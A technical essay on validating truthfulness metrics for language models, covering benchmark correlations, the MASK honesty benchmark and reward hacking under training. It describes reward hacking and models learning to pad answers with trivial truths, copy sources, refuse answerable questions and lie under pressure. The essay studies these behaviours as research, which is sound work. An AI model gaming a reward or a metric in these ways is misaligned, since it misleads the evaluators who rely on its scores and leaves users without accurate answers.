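In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed judging a measure by its whole pattern of correlations. It should correlate strongly with other measures of the same attribute, which they called convergent validity, and more weakly with measures of different attributes, which they called discriminant validity. They also proposed measuring every attribute by every method and putting the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix, which shows whether scores agree only because they come from the same method.

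The invented matrix below covers two attributes of language models, truthfulness and general ability. One benchmark for each attribute uses multiple-choice questions, and another has a judge grade written answers. Each number is the correlation between two benchmarks across the same set of models:

| | Truthfulness, multiple choice | Truthfulness, judge | Ability, multiple choice | Ability, judge |
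|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, multiple choice | 1 | | | |
| Truthfulness, judge | 0.64 | 1 | | |
| Ability, multiple choice | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1 | |
| Ability, judge | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1 |

The two truthfulness benchmarks correlate at 0.64, but this is weak evidence of convergent validity because each correlates at 0.80 with the ability benchmark that has the same format. A truthfulness benchmark and an ability benchmark with different formats correlate at 0.60, almost as strongly as the two truthfulness benchmarks do. The matrix therefore gives little reason to think that the truthfulness benchmarks measure anything beyond ability and skill with a format.

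If the attributes were distinct and format had little effect, the 0.64 could stay the same, but the correlations between truthfulness and ability would be much lower, perhaps 0.35 with a shared format and 0.25 without one. An evaluator who reported only the 0.64 couldn't tell these two situations apart.

### Metrics that disagree about the same claims

Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, compared five metrics that judge whether a document fully supports a claim. Two of them prompt general-purpose models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and three are specialised models from the MiniCheck series. The researchers ran them on 11 datasets with human labels (14 after splitting one into its four parts), covering summaries, answers based on retrieved documents and other question answering. The metrics should at least agree about whether a document supports a claim, though such agreement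 wouldn't show that they measure truth.

Two of the metrics, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4 Turbo, had similar average balanced accuracy, at 77.4% and 76.2%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of supported claims that a metric accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects.

However, the two metrics often rejected different claims. Godbole and Jia divided the number of claims that both metrics rejected by the number that at least one rejected. This overlap was below 50% on five of the 14 datasets and below 65% on nine. If each metric rejects 20 of 100 claims, with 12 in common, they agree on 84 claims but the overlap is 12/28, or 43%. A developer who reads the rejected claims to learn what a model gets wrong would get a rather different list from each metric.

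Equal balanced accuracy can also hide opposite tendencies. On ExpertQA, a set of long answers to questions, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and rejected 53% of unsupported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B did nearly the reverse. This affects the error rate that a metric reports for a model. Let u be the share of claims that are really unsupported, a the share of supported claims that the metric accepts, and r the share of unsupported claims that it rejects:

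reported error rate = ur + (1 − u)(1 − a)

Suppose 10% of a model's claims are unsupported. A metric with a = 0.9 and r = 0.6 reports an error rate of 15%, and one with a = 0.6 and r = 0.9 reports 45%. Both have a balanced accuracy of 75%.

Godbole and Jia found smaller errors, but in both directions. On TofuEval-MediaSum, a set of summaries, all five metrics had a balanced accuracy of 68–72%. Three underestimated the share of unsupported claims for every model that wrote summaries, and two overestimated it. GPT-4 Turbo's largest underestimate was 12.9 percentage points, or 29.8 points when the researchers counted a summary as supported only if all its claims were.

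A metric that misjudged every model by the same amount could still rank them correctly. To test whether the metrics compared models correctly, the researchers used human labels to find which pairs of models had significantly different error rates, then checked whether the metrics found the same differences. On the eight datasets with enough models to compare, GPT-4 Turbo was wrong about 26% of pairs on average, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B was wrong about 20%. The metrics erred by missing a significant difference or reporting one that the human labels did not show, but never by reversing one. Such mistakes are more likely when models have similar error rates, as many of these did.

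All five metrics tended to reject supported claims that shared few word pairs with the document, which penalises heavy paraphrasing. They also tended to accept unsupported claims that copied most of their wording from the document, catching only about half of these in summaries and long answers. Two metrics can therefore agree in rejecting a paraphrase because both respond to its wording, just as a detector and its labels can agree because both respond to length.

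Some metrics also have to split long documents into pieces and check a claim against each piece. If a claim combines facts from distant parts of the document, no single piece supports it. When Godbole and Jia split documents of more than 500 words for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, the model accepted fewer claims, especially where the split separated words that the claim used. Comparing metrics that all split documents wouldn't reveal this problem.

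The researchers acknowledge that some human labels may be wrong, which would affect the accuracy figures and estimated error rates. But the low overlap doesn't depend on the labels. When one metric accepts a claim and another rejects it, one of them is wrong about whether the document supports the claim, unless the claim or the standard of support is ambiguous.

### Fifty-six benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted Campbell and Fiske's approach to whole benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and assigned each benchmark to one of eleven concepts, four for capability and seven for safety. These included reasoning, knowledge, bias and refusal of harmful requests. They noted what each benchmark was meant to measure, according to its paper, then used categories from HELM, an earlier benchmark collection, where available and grouped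 the remaining benchmarks themselves. They then excluded four benchmarks that hardly separated the models and four whose rankings depended on whether models followed the answer format.

They computed a Spearman correlation for each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks. The correlation is 1 if both benchmarks rank the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated. They then compared the average correlation for pairs with the same concept with that for pairs with different concepts. If the concepts are distinct, the average should be higher for pairs with the same concept.

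For capability concepts other than summarisation, benchmarks for the same concept agreed with each other, on average, about as much as they agreed with benchmarks for other concepts. Two knowledge benchmarks, for example, ranked models about as similarly as a knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark did. For some safety concepts, including bias and refusal, benchmarks for the same concept often correlated weakly or even negatively with each other.

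Desai and colleagues found that sharing a format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks better than sharing a concept did. With the other factor held constant, sharing a format (multiple choice, written answers that must match exactly, or written answers graded by a judge) had a coefficient of 0.275, compared with 0.138 for sharing a concept. The correlations in the invented matrix also depend more on format than on the attribute.

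The study doesn't show whether truthfulness benchmarks agree with each other, because truthfulness wasn't one of its concepts. Following HELM, Desai and colleagues classified TruthfulQA under knowledge, together with benchmarks such as MMLU and a set of medical exam questions. They excluded WikiFact, a set of factual questions, because of problems with its answer format. A high correlation between TruthfulQA and MMLU counts as convergence if both measure knowledge, as their classification implies, but as a failure to discriminate if TruthfulQA is meant to measure something else.

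Their test for mislabelled benchmarks could help to decide between these interpretations. It measures how much more strongly a benchmark correlates, on average, with benchmarks of another concept than with others of its own, ignoring whether correlations are positive or negative. For accuracy on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, the average correlation was 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. To apply the test to TruthfulQA, researchers would need several other truthfulness benchmarks, preferably with different formats.

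Researchers comparing these measures would also need to define truthfulness. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 language model benchmarks. They found problems with the phenomena the benchmarks are meant to measure, the tasks they use and the ways they score answers that undermine the conclusions people draw. Without a clear definition, even a low correlation between two truthfulness benchmarks is ambiguous, because one might be faulty, or one might test resistance to misconceptions while the other tests recall of obscure facts.

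### General ability as a rival explanation

Desai and colleagues didn't control for general ability, so it may explain much of the similarity between their capability benchmarks. A capable model tends to do well on most tests, so two truthfulness benchmarks could rank models similarly even if neither measures truthfulness.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) estimated how closely TruthfulQA scores followed general capability. It combined 12 capability benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into one capability score using the first principal component, the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. This score accounted for 70.8% of that variation in chat models. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice score correlated at 0.81 with the capability score and at 0.83 with the computation used in training. In base models,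 which developers haven't yet trained to follow instructions, its correlation with capability was 0.70.

The capability score accounts for 70.8% of the variation, so a typical capability benchmark correlates with it at about √0.708, or 0.84. TruthfulQA was therefore almost as closely related to general ability as the benchmarks used to define it, at least among models available in 2024.

If two truthfulness benchmarks each correlate with ability at 0.81, they will correlate with each other at about 0.81², or 0.66, even if ability is all they have in common. A partial correlation removes this shared part. For benchmarks x and y and ability z:

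r(xy, given z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²))

If measures x and y correlate at 0.66, their partial correlation controlling for ability is close to 0. If they correlate at 0.80, the partial correlation is about 0.42, which suggests that they share something besides ability. That could still be a common format rather than truthfulness.

### Whether able models are more truthful

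One reply is that more able models really are more truthful. They know more, so if they are honest, fewer of their statements will be false, and even a perfect truthfulness metric would correlate with ability. Similarly, children's scores on a vocabulary test rise with age, but the test can still measure vocabulary if it distinguishes between children of the same age.

TruthfulQA's history gives this reply some support. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) note in *The MASK Benchmark* that scores at first fell as models grew, because larger models repeated misconceptions more often, but later rose with scale. A benchmark that simply measured ability should have given larger models higher scores from the start. The later rise may reflect better knowledge, but developers may also have trained models to avoid these particular misconceptions.

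If more capable models are more truthful because they know more facts, a partial correlation that controls for ability also removes some of the truthfulness. So neither a low partial correlation nor a high ordinary correlation proves that a metric measures only ability.

A more informative test would compare how often the metric accepts false claims of similar difficulty from strong and weak models. If it accepts 20% of the strong models' false claims and 5% of the weak models', it is probably responding to some feature of how strong models write. Godbole and Jia found a possible sign of this in judgments of whether sources support claims. On summaries of recent news, GPT-4 Turbo overestimated the room for improvement by 7.3 percentage points for smaller models and 0.8 for larger ones.

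### Separating accuracy from honesty

The MASK benchmark tries to separate what a model knows from whether it states what it believes. It contains 1,500 examples, each about a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The procedure has three steps:

1. Ask the model about the fact several times in neutral terms. If the answers are consistent, they count as its belief.
2. Put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as writing a press statement for an organisation that would benefit from it.
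3. Have a judge extract the model's answer from each response, then compare the answers automatically.

Accuracy is the share of examples on which the model's belief matches the facts. It lies if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and its honesty score is 1 minus the share of examples on which it lies. On a sample of 150 examples, the automatic results agreed with manual labels 86.4% of the time.

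Across 27 models, training compute correlated positively with accuracy (0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). This is evidence of discriminant validity, because the two scores rank models very differently even though they use many of the same questions and the same judging process.

Part of the negative correlation may come from how honesty is scored. A model with no consistent belief about a fact can't lie about it under this definition, and Ren and colleagues found that larger models had consistent beliefs more often. Suppose two models each contradict 40% of their beliefs under pressure. If the first has consistent beliefs on 50% of the examples and the second on 90%, the first lies on 20% of all examples and the second on 36%. Their honesty scores are then 80% and 64%, although they are equally likely to contradict a belief they hold.

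Ren and colleagues describe accuracy as a measure of truthfulness, but they define accuracy by a model's beliefs, whereas Evans and colleagues define truthfulness by its statements. Beliefs and statements usually match when a model answers a neutral question without pressure to lie, as on most truthfulness benchmarks, so truthfulness should correlate strongly with ability there. Under pressure, an able model can state a false poverty rate even when it believes the correct one. Such statements directly test whether a metric tracks truth or ability, because a metric that tracks truth should reject them however able the model is.

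## What happens when models are trained on the score

Agreement rates and correlations show how a metric behaves on text from models that were not trained to score well on it. Developers also use truthfulness metrics as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model writes several answers to each prompt, the metric scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is a severe test of the metric's validity because training reinforces high-scoring answers whether or not they are true, which can expose errors that no evaluator thought to look for.

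### How a rare error becomes common

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are true and score 0.8, 39% are false and score 0.2, and 1% are false but score a perfect 1 because of some feature they share. With a cutoff of 0.5, the metric classifies 99% of these answers correctly.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour. With the standard penalty, training that runs to completion gives each kind of answer a new share proportional to

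old share × e^(score / β)

where β is the weight of the penalty. A lower β means stronger optimisation:

| | True | False, rejected | False, accepted | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.57 |
| β = 0.10 | 89% | 0.1% | 11% | 0.82 |
| β = 0.05 | 52% | 0% | 48% | 0.90 |
| β = 0.03 | 7% | 0% | 93% | 0.99 |

Mild optimisation helps, because it removes the ordinary false answers. Stronger optimisation replaces true answers with the false ones that score best, and the metric's accuracy falls to 7% although its code hasn't changed. The average score rises in every row, so it doesn't reveal this drop in accuracy.

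Researchers call this reward hacking and often explain it by Goodhart's law, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) summarises as the tendency of a proxy to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that a proxy is unhackable across all possible behaviour only if it ranks all behaviour exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant.

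Almost every metric fails such a strict standard. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser one, which counts training on a proxy as reward hacking if it leaves the true reward lower than under some base behaviour. In its traffic example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes when people drive normally, but a system trained on average speed did worse than typical human drivers. By this standard, only the last two rows of the table count as reward hacking.

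*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports the same pattern in a task where an exact check exists. Training on the exact check raised the true reward on new problems from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. Training on a weakened check produced a score of 0.940 on that check but lowered the true reward to 0.667. The training method was the same in both cases, so the weakened check caused the decline.

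### Padding an answer with trivial truths

Factual precision is easy to exploit. A biography with 20 claims, 14 of them supported, has a precision of 0.70. Adding "He is a human" ten times raises it to 24/30, or 0.80, and adding it forty times raises it to 0.90, without correcting any of the six unsupported claims.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *CORE* that models easily learn this kind of trick. They trained Mistral 7B to write biographies full of obvious statements, which scored 83.0% on FActScore, compared with 54.0% for the model's normal biographies. GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, reached 82.2% after the same training.

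Their remedy, Core, adds a filter between the splitter and the verifier. It first gives each claim c a weight based on how surprising it is:

w(c) = −log P(c | H)

H is a set of statements that hold for almost any subject in the domain, such as "he is a person". An obvious claim has a probability near 1 and so a weight near 0. Core then selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim entails another.

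The ten repetitions entail each other, so Core can keep at most one. Subtracting a small constant from every weight makes the remaining copy's weight negative, so Core drops it too. If the original 20 claims are distinct and informative, the score returns to 14/20, or 0.70.

Core also penalizes a model that lists every possibility. "The coin lands heads and tails" splits into one true claim and one false one, which gives a precision of 50%. But the combined claim is more surprising than its two parts together, so Core selects it instead, and the score is 0.

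With Core, FActScore rated Mistral's obvious biographies at 36.2% and GPT-2's at 0.7%, while the normal ones still scored 49.6%. Core's filter measures how surprising a claim is, but the original metric still verifies it, so a surprising falsehood that the verifier accepts counts as supported. Jiang and colleagues tested Core on text designed to exploit the original metrics, so their results don't show how well it would work if developers trained a model on the Core-adjusted score.

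### Adding detail and relevance to the reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward to block several shortcuts at once. If an answer has T claims and VeriScore counts F of them as supported, then

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μJ

The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The second rewards detail, but each further fact adds less than the one before. J is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 otherwise, which discourages irrelevant answers. Answers in the wrong format receive −1.

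Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several combinations of these terms and averaged the results over six benchmarks. The win rate is based on comparisons in which GPT-4o chose between the trained model's answer and the original model's:

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
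| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The main model was trained with a reward for precision and relevance. Its precision rose by 23.1 percentage points, and it wrote 23% more supported claims than the original model. Rewarding only precision and detail produced the highest precision but the lowest win rate, because the model padded its answers with correct but general statements. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

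Chen and colleagues used VeriScore for both training and evaluation, though with different language models inside it, and did not have people check the results. They acknowledge that the model may have adapted to VeriScore's quirks. The gain in precision is therefore weaker evidence of greater accuracy than the same gain on an independent measure would be.

### Copying instead of writing

Rewards for source support have a different weakness, which is that a model can raise its score by copying from the source. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions from supplied passages, with a reward equal to the share of sentences that a checker counted as supported. Copied sentences nearly always pass. In one set of human labels, 1.9% of copied sentences lacked support, compared with 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves. At those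 rates, a model that goes from copying 40% of its sentences to 80% would raise its supported share from 91.9% to 96.0%, even if its own sentences were no more reliable.

When Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B this way, its reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9. The share of its text that was copied rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and its average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. A separate score for whether its responses contained the expected answers fell from 45.5 to 27.6.

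Penalties that limited one shortcut, copying, increased another, refusing to answer. A penalty for moving away from the original model held the copying rate near its original level, but refusals rose from 6.1% to 14.7%. A direct penalty on copying reduced the rate to 11.8%, but the model then refused 64.5% of the questions.

Pham and colleagues had more success with a reward that credits a sentence only if the model didn't copy it, the passages support it and the question alone doesn't. When people checked the output of another model, Llama-3.1-8B, the share of unsupported sentences had fallen from 33.2% to 24.8%. A close paraphrase still counts as the model's own sentence, so a model can still copy with small changes.

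### Five training methods compared

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods of training models to be more accurate. One was the method of Chen and colleagues, which they call FactGRPO. FLAME and FactAlign train models on answers that a factuality metric has already scored. KnowRL and FAITH reward short answers and take account of what a model doesn't know.

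None of the published results reproduced in full. Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to the same base model and found no substantial improvement on a common set of benchmarks. This is weak evidence against the methods at full scale, because the training budgets were smaller than in the original work. Their FactGRPO run had 400 steps, about a tenth of the original training, and improved precision by roughly a tenth of the published amount.

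Their comparison of the rewards is more informative. They scored each method's answers with every method's reward, leaving out FAITH's answers because most were too short to compare. FLAME's reward gave the original model's answers higher scores than FLAME's own. KnowRL's and FAITH's rewards gave FLAME's answers higher scores than the original model's, although FLAME did not score higher than the original model on any of the benchmarks. FactGRPO's reward gave FactGRPO's answers higher scores only because the other answers failed its format check. If the rewards all measured accuracy, their scores should have agreed much better.

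Amatya and colleagues conclude that the rewards credit length, format or brevity:

- Length: at a precision of 0.7, FactGRPO's first term is 0.64 for an answer with 10 claims and 0.68 for one with 40. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model replied that it had no information about him and described garden designers in general. The answer scored 0.93 on this term, and the relevance term, worth at most 0.1, could do little to offset it.
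- Brevity: FAITH's average biography fell from 274 words to 3, mostly because its first stage of training used short answers. It had the highest precision of any method on biographies, with 0.4 supported claims per answer. The original model had 12.
- Refusal: KnowRL's reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns 3p − 1 on average, so refusing pays more whenever p is below two thirds.

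KnowRL's published model illustrates the last point. On 500 SimpleQA questions, its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, but its refusal rate rose from 10.2% to 93.0% and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

### Judges as rewards

A judge can also supply the reward when no answer key exists. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied which of a grader's verdicts affect a model's answers to new questions. In 814 training runs, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1 point, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer.

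Training on verdicts about single answers had little effect beyond the training questions. One grader accepted an arbitrary 35% of all possible wrong answers. Models trained on its verdicts memorised the individual errors it rewarded. After training, it accepted 83–85% of their wrong answers on the training questions but only 35–36% on new questions, the rate expected by chance.

Training on correct verdicts also did little to improve answers to new questions. Training with an answer key, or with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge, corrected about one answer in a hundred on these questions. The trained models were no better at choosing which questions to answer than untrained models that sampled 32 answers and abstained if these disagreed.

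The judge's verdicts on a kind of question transferred strongly to the trained model. To teach caution, Yue and Vance made one judge accept only answers that it rated above about 0.98. Among the 750 training questions, Llama correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. For example, it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it had rated that answer 0.96.

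Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 former states. After training, it refused to name 98% of them, even though none were in the training questions. It still named nearly all present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused, so training had not erased them.

To test whether the twelve verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance changed only those verdicts by hand. With a grader that accepted about as many answers as the answer key did, Llama refused 5% of the questions about former-state capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them all. In both cases, the models refused only 6–8% of all new questions, so a developer monitoring the overall refusal rate would have missed the change.

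A majority vote of five judges didn't solve the problem, because the judges rejected the same correct answers. Llama and Qwen still refused most questions about capitals of former states that they had answered correctly before training. Training on an answer key can also cause unnecessary refusals. On one dataset, the key marked 37–39% of correct answers wrong, across all kinds of question, and Llama learned to refuse 70% of new questions.

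The form of an answer also transferred to new questions. When a grader rewarded long answers, models wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. In another run, trained without the penalty for moving away from the original model, a model answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted. A rewarded falsehood can therefore spread beyond its training questions if it is general enough to fit any question.

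### Trivial truths, accepted falsehoods and needless refusals

Training on a truthfulness metric can make a model state trivial truths, refuse questions it could answer, or state falsehoods that the metric scores as true. Only the last involves a mistake about whether a statement is true.

If a model pads an answer by repeating the true statement "He is a human" ten times, a perfect measure of truth would correctly mark it true each time. Better verification therefore can't prevent padding. The reward has to include something besides truth, such as relevance or how much a reader learns.

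Accepted falsehoods require a better check. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a task in which a model replaces each of six digits with a pair of digits from a table, but the verifier checks only the last pair. It accepts every correct answer, but gives the same reward to an answer with five wrong pairs. A lenient judge had a similar effect in Yue and Vance's study. Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions after training with that judge, compared with 11 after training with the answer key.

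For longer texts, padding may be the more common problem. Amatya and colleagues had two annotators check 300 claims against search results. Where the annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the claims VeriScore had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. The audit measures whether search results support a claim, which doesn't establish that the claim is true.

The points KnowRL's reward assigns would encourage refusals even with a perfect grader. The refusals about former states began because the judge wrongly rejected correct answers. But the trained model's "I don't know" made no false claim about Rome, so a metric that scores only what a model states can't detect the loss of correct answers.

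### Monitoring and training

A metric may be valid for monitoring a model but unfit for training one. In monitoring, an evaluator uses the metric to estimate how many of a model's existing claims are true. If the evaluator has measured the metric's error rates on similar text, those rates should roughly hold. Training changes the text in response to the metric, so the measured rates no longer apply. This fits the view of Salaudeen and colleagues that validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from a test.

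A metric that can be exploited may still have tracked truth before models were trained on it, though a critic could object that it never did and that monitoring merely failed to reveal this. Tracking depends on surroundings, just as Henry's ability to recognize barns by sight depends on whether the countryside is full of papier-mâché ones. If false answers that score well are very rare, the metric can track truth for most of what a model writes. Training on the score makes such answers common.

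The line between monitoring a model with a score and training on that score isn't sharp, because a developer who never trains on the score may still use it to choose among answers. If 1% of answers are false but get a perfect score, the probability that at least one appears among 100 samples is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and a filter that keeps the highest-scoring answer may well select it. Repeatedly choosing the model version with the best score has a similar but slower effect. Monitoring is safest when the score affects neither the training nor the choice of model.

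Training on one metric and monitoring with another helps only if the two have different weaknesses. Pham and colleagues trained with one checker and evaluated with a judge that came from a different model family and was never used in training. They also measured copying, length and refusals separately. Chen and colleagues changed the models inside VeriScore but kept its method of counting claims, so both versions would reward padding, and only the win rate revealed the problem.

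Conversely, a signal can be useful for training but poor as a measure of truth. Yue and Vance rewarded each model for giving the answer that at least 20 of the model's 32 original samples agreed on, and for abstaining when there was no such answer. On new questions, this worked almost as well as training with the answer key, with an average difference of 0.2 points on a 0–100 scale. The models also kept about nine in ten of the former-state capitals they had known.

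The method did worse for Qwen on TriviaQA, where the model was overconfident and its answers were right only half the time even when 29 of the 32 samples agreed. Agreement between samples also can't expose consistent misconceptions. It can still teach a model when to abstain, because that requires only a rough guide to which answers are guesses.

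## Testing a metric on claims outside its benchmark

A metric's error rates can differ from those measured on a benchmark when the subject changes, when a different model writes the text, or when developers train on the score. To find the rates that apply in practice, an evaluator has to collect the kind of claims people will score with the metric, establish which are true without relying on it, and compare those findings with its scores.

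### The target population

The target population is the set of claims to which someone will apply the metric. "Factual claims in a hospital chatbot's English answers to patients in March" is precise enough to sample from, because an evaluator can list the answers and draw from them, while "claims made by language models" is too vague. A good description names the model that writes the text, the subjects, the usual length of an answer and the period.

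Target populations differ in how far they lie from the benchmark. For a judge trained on answers to the question about smashing a mirror, the steps might be:

| Claims | Example |
|---|---|
| New answers to old questions | Another model's answer about smashing a mirror |
| New questions in familiar subjects | An answer about black cats and bad luck |
| New subjects | An answer about the dose of a medicine |
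| Claims nobody can yet settle | A forecast of an election in 2028 |

A good result in one row is weak evidence of good results in the rows below it. For example, probes that worked on one kind of task often did worse on another.

### What the validation of TruthfulQA's judge covered

Lin and colleagues trained the model GPT-judge in 2021 to label answers to TruthfulQA, and its validation covered only the top row. Each training example contained a question, an answer and a label. About 6,900 of the answers were reference answers and about 15,500 came from language models, an average of 27 labelled answers for each of the 817 questions.

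To validate the judge, the researchers held out one family of models at a time, trained the judge on answers from the other families, and compared its verdicts with human labels on the held-out answers. They kept every question in the training set and said they aimed to evaluate answers to TruthfulQA's questions only, "with no need to generalize to new questions". A judge that had only learned which answers were right for each question could therefore have done well on this test.

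Even on new answers, GPT-judge's agreement with human labels varied more widely than the reported range of 90–96%. It was 96.2% for the largest GPT-3 model with the standard prompt, but 79.8% when a different prompt led the same model to write longer answers. GPT-judge often marked qualified or indirect answers as false. One answer jokingly gave the monster as the largest animal in Loch Ness, then correctly named the Atlantic salmon, and GPT-judge marked it false.

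The judge's verdicts matched the labels on 89.5% of the human participant's answers. But 94% of those answers were true, so marking every answer "true" would have matched the labels more often.

GPT-judge ranked models correctly within each family but was less reliable when comparing models from different families. Human evaluators rated 58.1% of answers true for GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, and 58.0% for the smallest UnifiedQA model. GPT-judge rated 57.2% and 63.2% true, respectively.

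Researchers could use the same data to test a metric on new questions by holding out whole questions with all their answers, and on new subjects by holding out each of the benchmark's 38 categories in turn. Neither test would show how well the metric works in real use, since Lin and colleagues wrote the questions themselves and warned that scores might over- or underestimate the truthfulness of a deployed system.

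A judge built on a recent model may also have been trained on the held-out questions. Bang and colleagues cite evidence that TruthfulQA is likely to be in many models' training data. Their benchmark generates new questions for each evaluation. This makes memorisation less likely, but scores must then stay stable across question sets.

### Random samples labelled by experts

The most direct test is to have experts label a random sample of claims from real use. Two experts label each claim independently, and a third resolves disagreements. None of them should see the metric's score, because an expert who sees a score of 0.97 may look less carefully for a mistake.

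*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for choosing a judge for an AI dental hygiene coach. The earlier steps check judges' scores for missing values, bias and agreement with other judges. In the proposed final step, experts grade responses without seeing the judges' scores. No dental hygiene expert has graded the responses so far.

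DeShong and colleagues propose using the agreement between two experts as a baseline for the agreement between judge and expert. If two cardiologists agree on 85% of claims, a metric that agrees with each of them on 84% does about as well as a second cardiologist by this standard.

Errors in the labels limit how small an error rate the test can detect. An outside researcher who checked 100 pairs of reference answers from TruthfulQA disagreed with the key on seven, although Lin and colleagues suspected that some of these were the researcher's mistakes. With labels this unreliable, an evaluator can't confidently distinguish a metric that is wrong about 3% of claims from one that is wrong about 6%.

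A random sample also reveals little about rare subjects. If 1% of a chatbot's claims concern drug interactions, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of them. If the experts make the same mistake as the metric, the sample won't reveal it. Experts will leave some claims unlabelled because nobody can settle them. The evaluator should report how many, since the measured error rates don't apply to those claims.

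### Correcting the observed rate

Once an evaluator knows how often a metric accepts true and false claims, a simple correction gives the share of claims that are really true. Let t be that share, o the observed share that the metric accepts, a the true acceptance rate (the share of true claims it accepts) and f the false acceptance rate. The accepted claims consist of true claims and false ones:

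o = at + f(1 − t)

Solving for t gives

t = (o − f) / (a − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this formula and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Suppose a metric accepts 78% of a model's claims, and its false acceptance rate is 0.10 in the benchmark's subjects but 0.30 in a new one:

| | Benchmark's subjects | New subject |
|---|---|---|
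| Observed rate | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| True acceptance rate | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| False acceptance rate | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Corrected true rate | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Share of accepted claims that are false | 2.6% | 10% |

The corrected rate falls by only six points, but a user who relies on accepted claims will encounter nearly four times as many false ones.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that whether the observed rate is too high or too low depends on the share of claims that are true. If a judge accepts 30% of false claims and rejects 10% of true ones, the observed rate is too high when fewer than 75% of claims are true and too low when more than 75% are. The errors also shrink the observed differences between models. With the rates for the new subject in the table, two models whose claims are 60% and 80% true have observed rates of 69%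 and 82%, so a 20-point gap appears as 13 points.

Lee and colleagues report that the correction stays unbiased when the claims used to measure the error rates differ in distribution from those being scored. The share of true claims can differ between the two sets, but a and f must still be the same in both. An evaluator who used the benchmark's f of 0.10 in the new subject would report 0.80 when the correct figure is 0.74.

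Researchers often have to assume that error rates measured on labelled items also hold for unlabelled ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that one set of human labels can serve for several models only if the judge errs equally often on all of them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrected for the errors of a classifier that looked for similar pairs among 65,704 pairs from reviews of scientific papers. The labelled set contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human, and the paper calls the assumption that the error rates hold for those pairs "plausible but untested".

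An impossible corrected rate can be a sign of a bad assumption. For example, if the observed rate is 0.97, with a = 0.95 and f = 0.10, the corrected rate is 1.02. Sampling error can cause a small excess like this, but a large one means that the error rates don't apply to these claims.

### How many claims to label

To estimate a false acceptance rate to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about

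n = 1.96² × f(1 − f) / d²

false claims. For a rate near 0.30 and a margin of five percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0025, or about 323.

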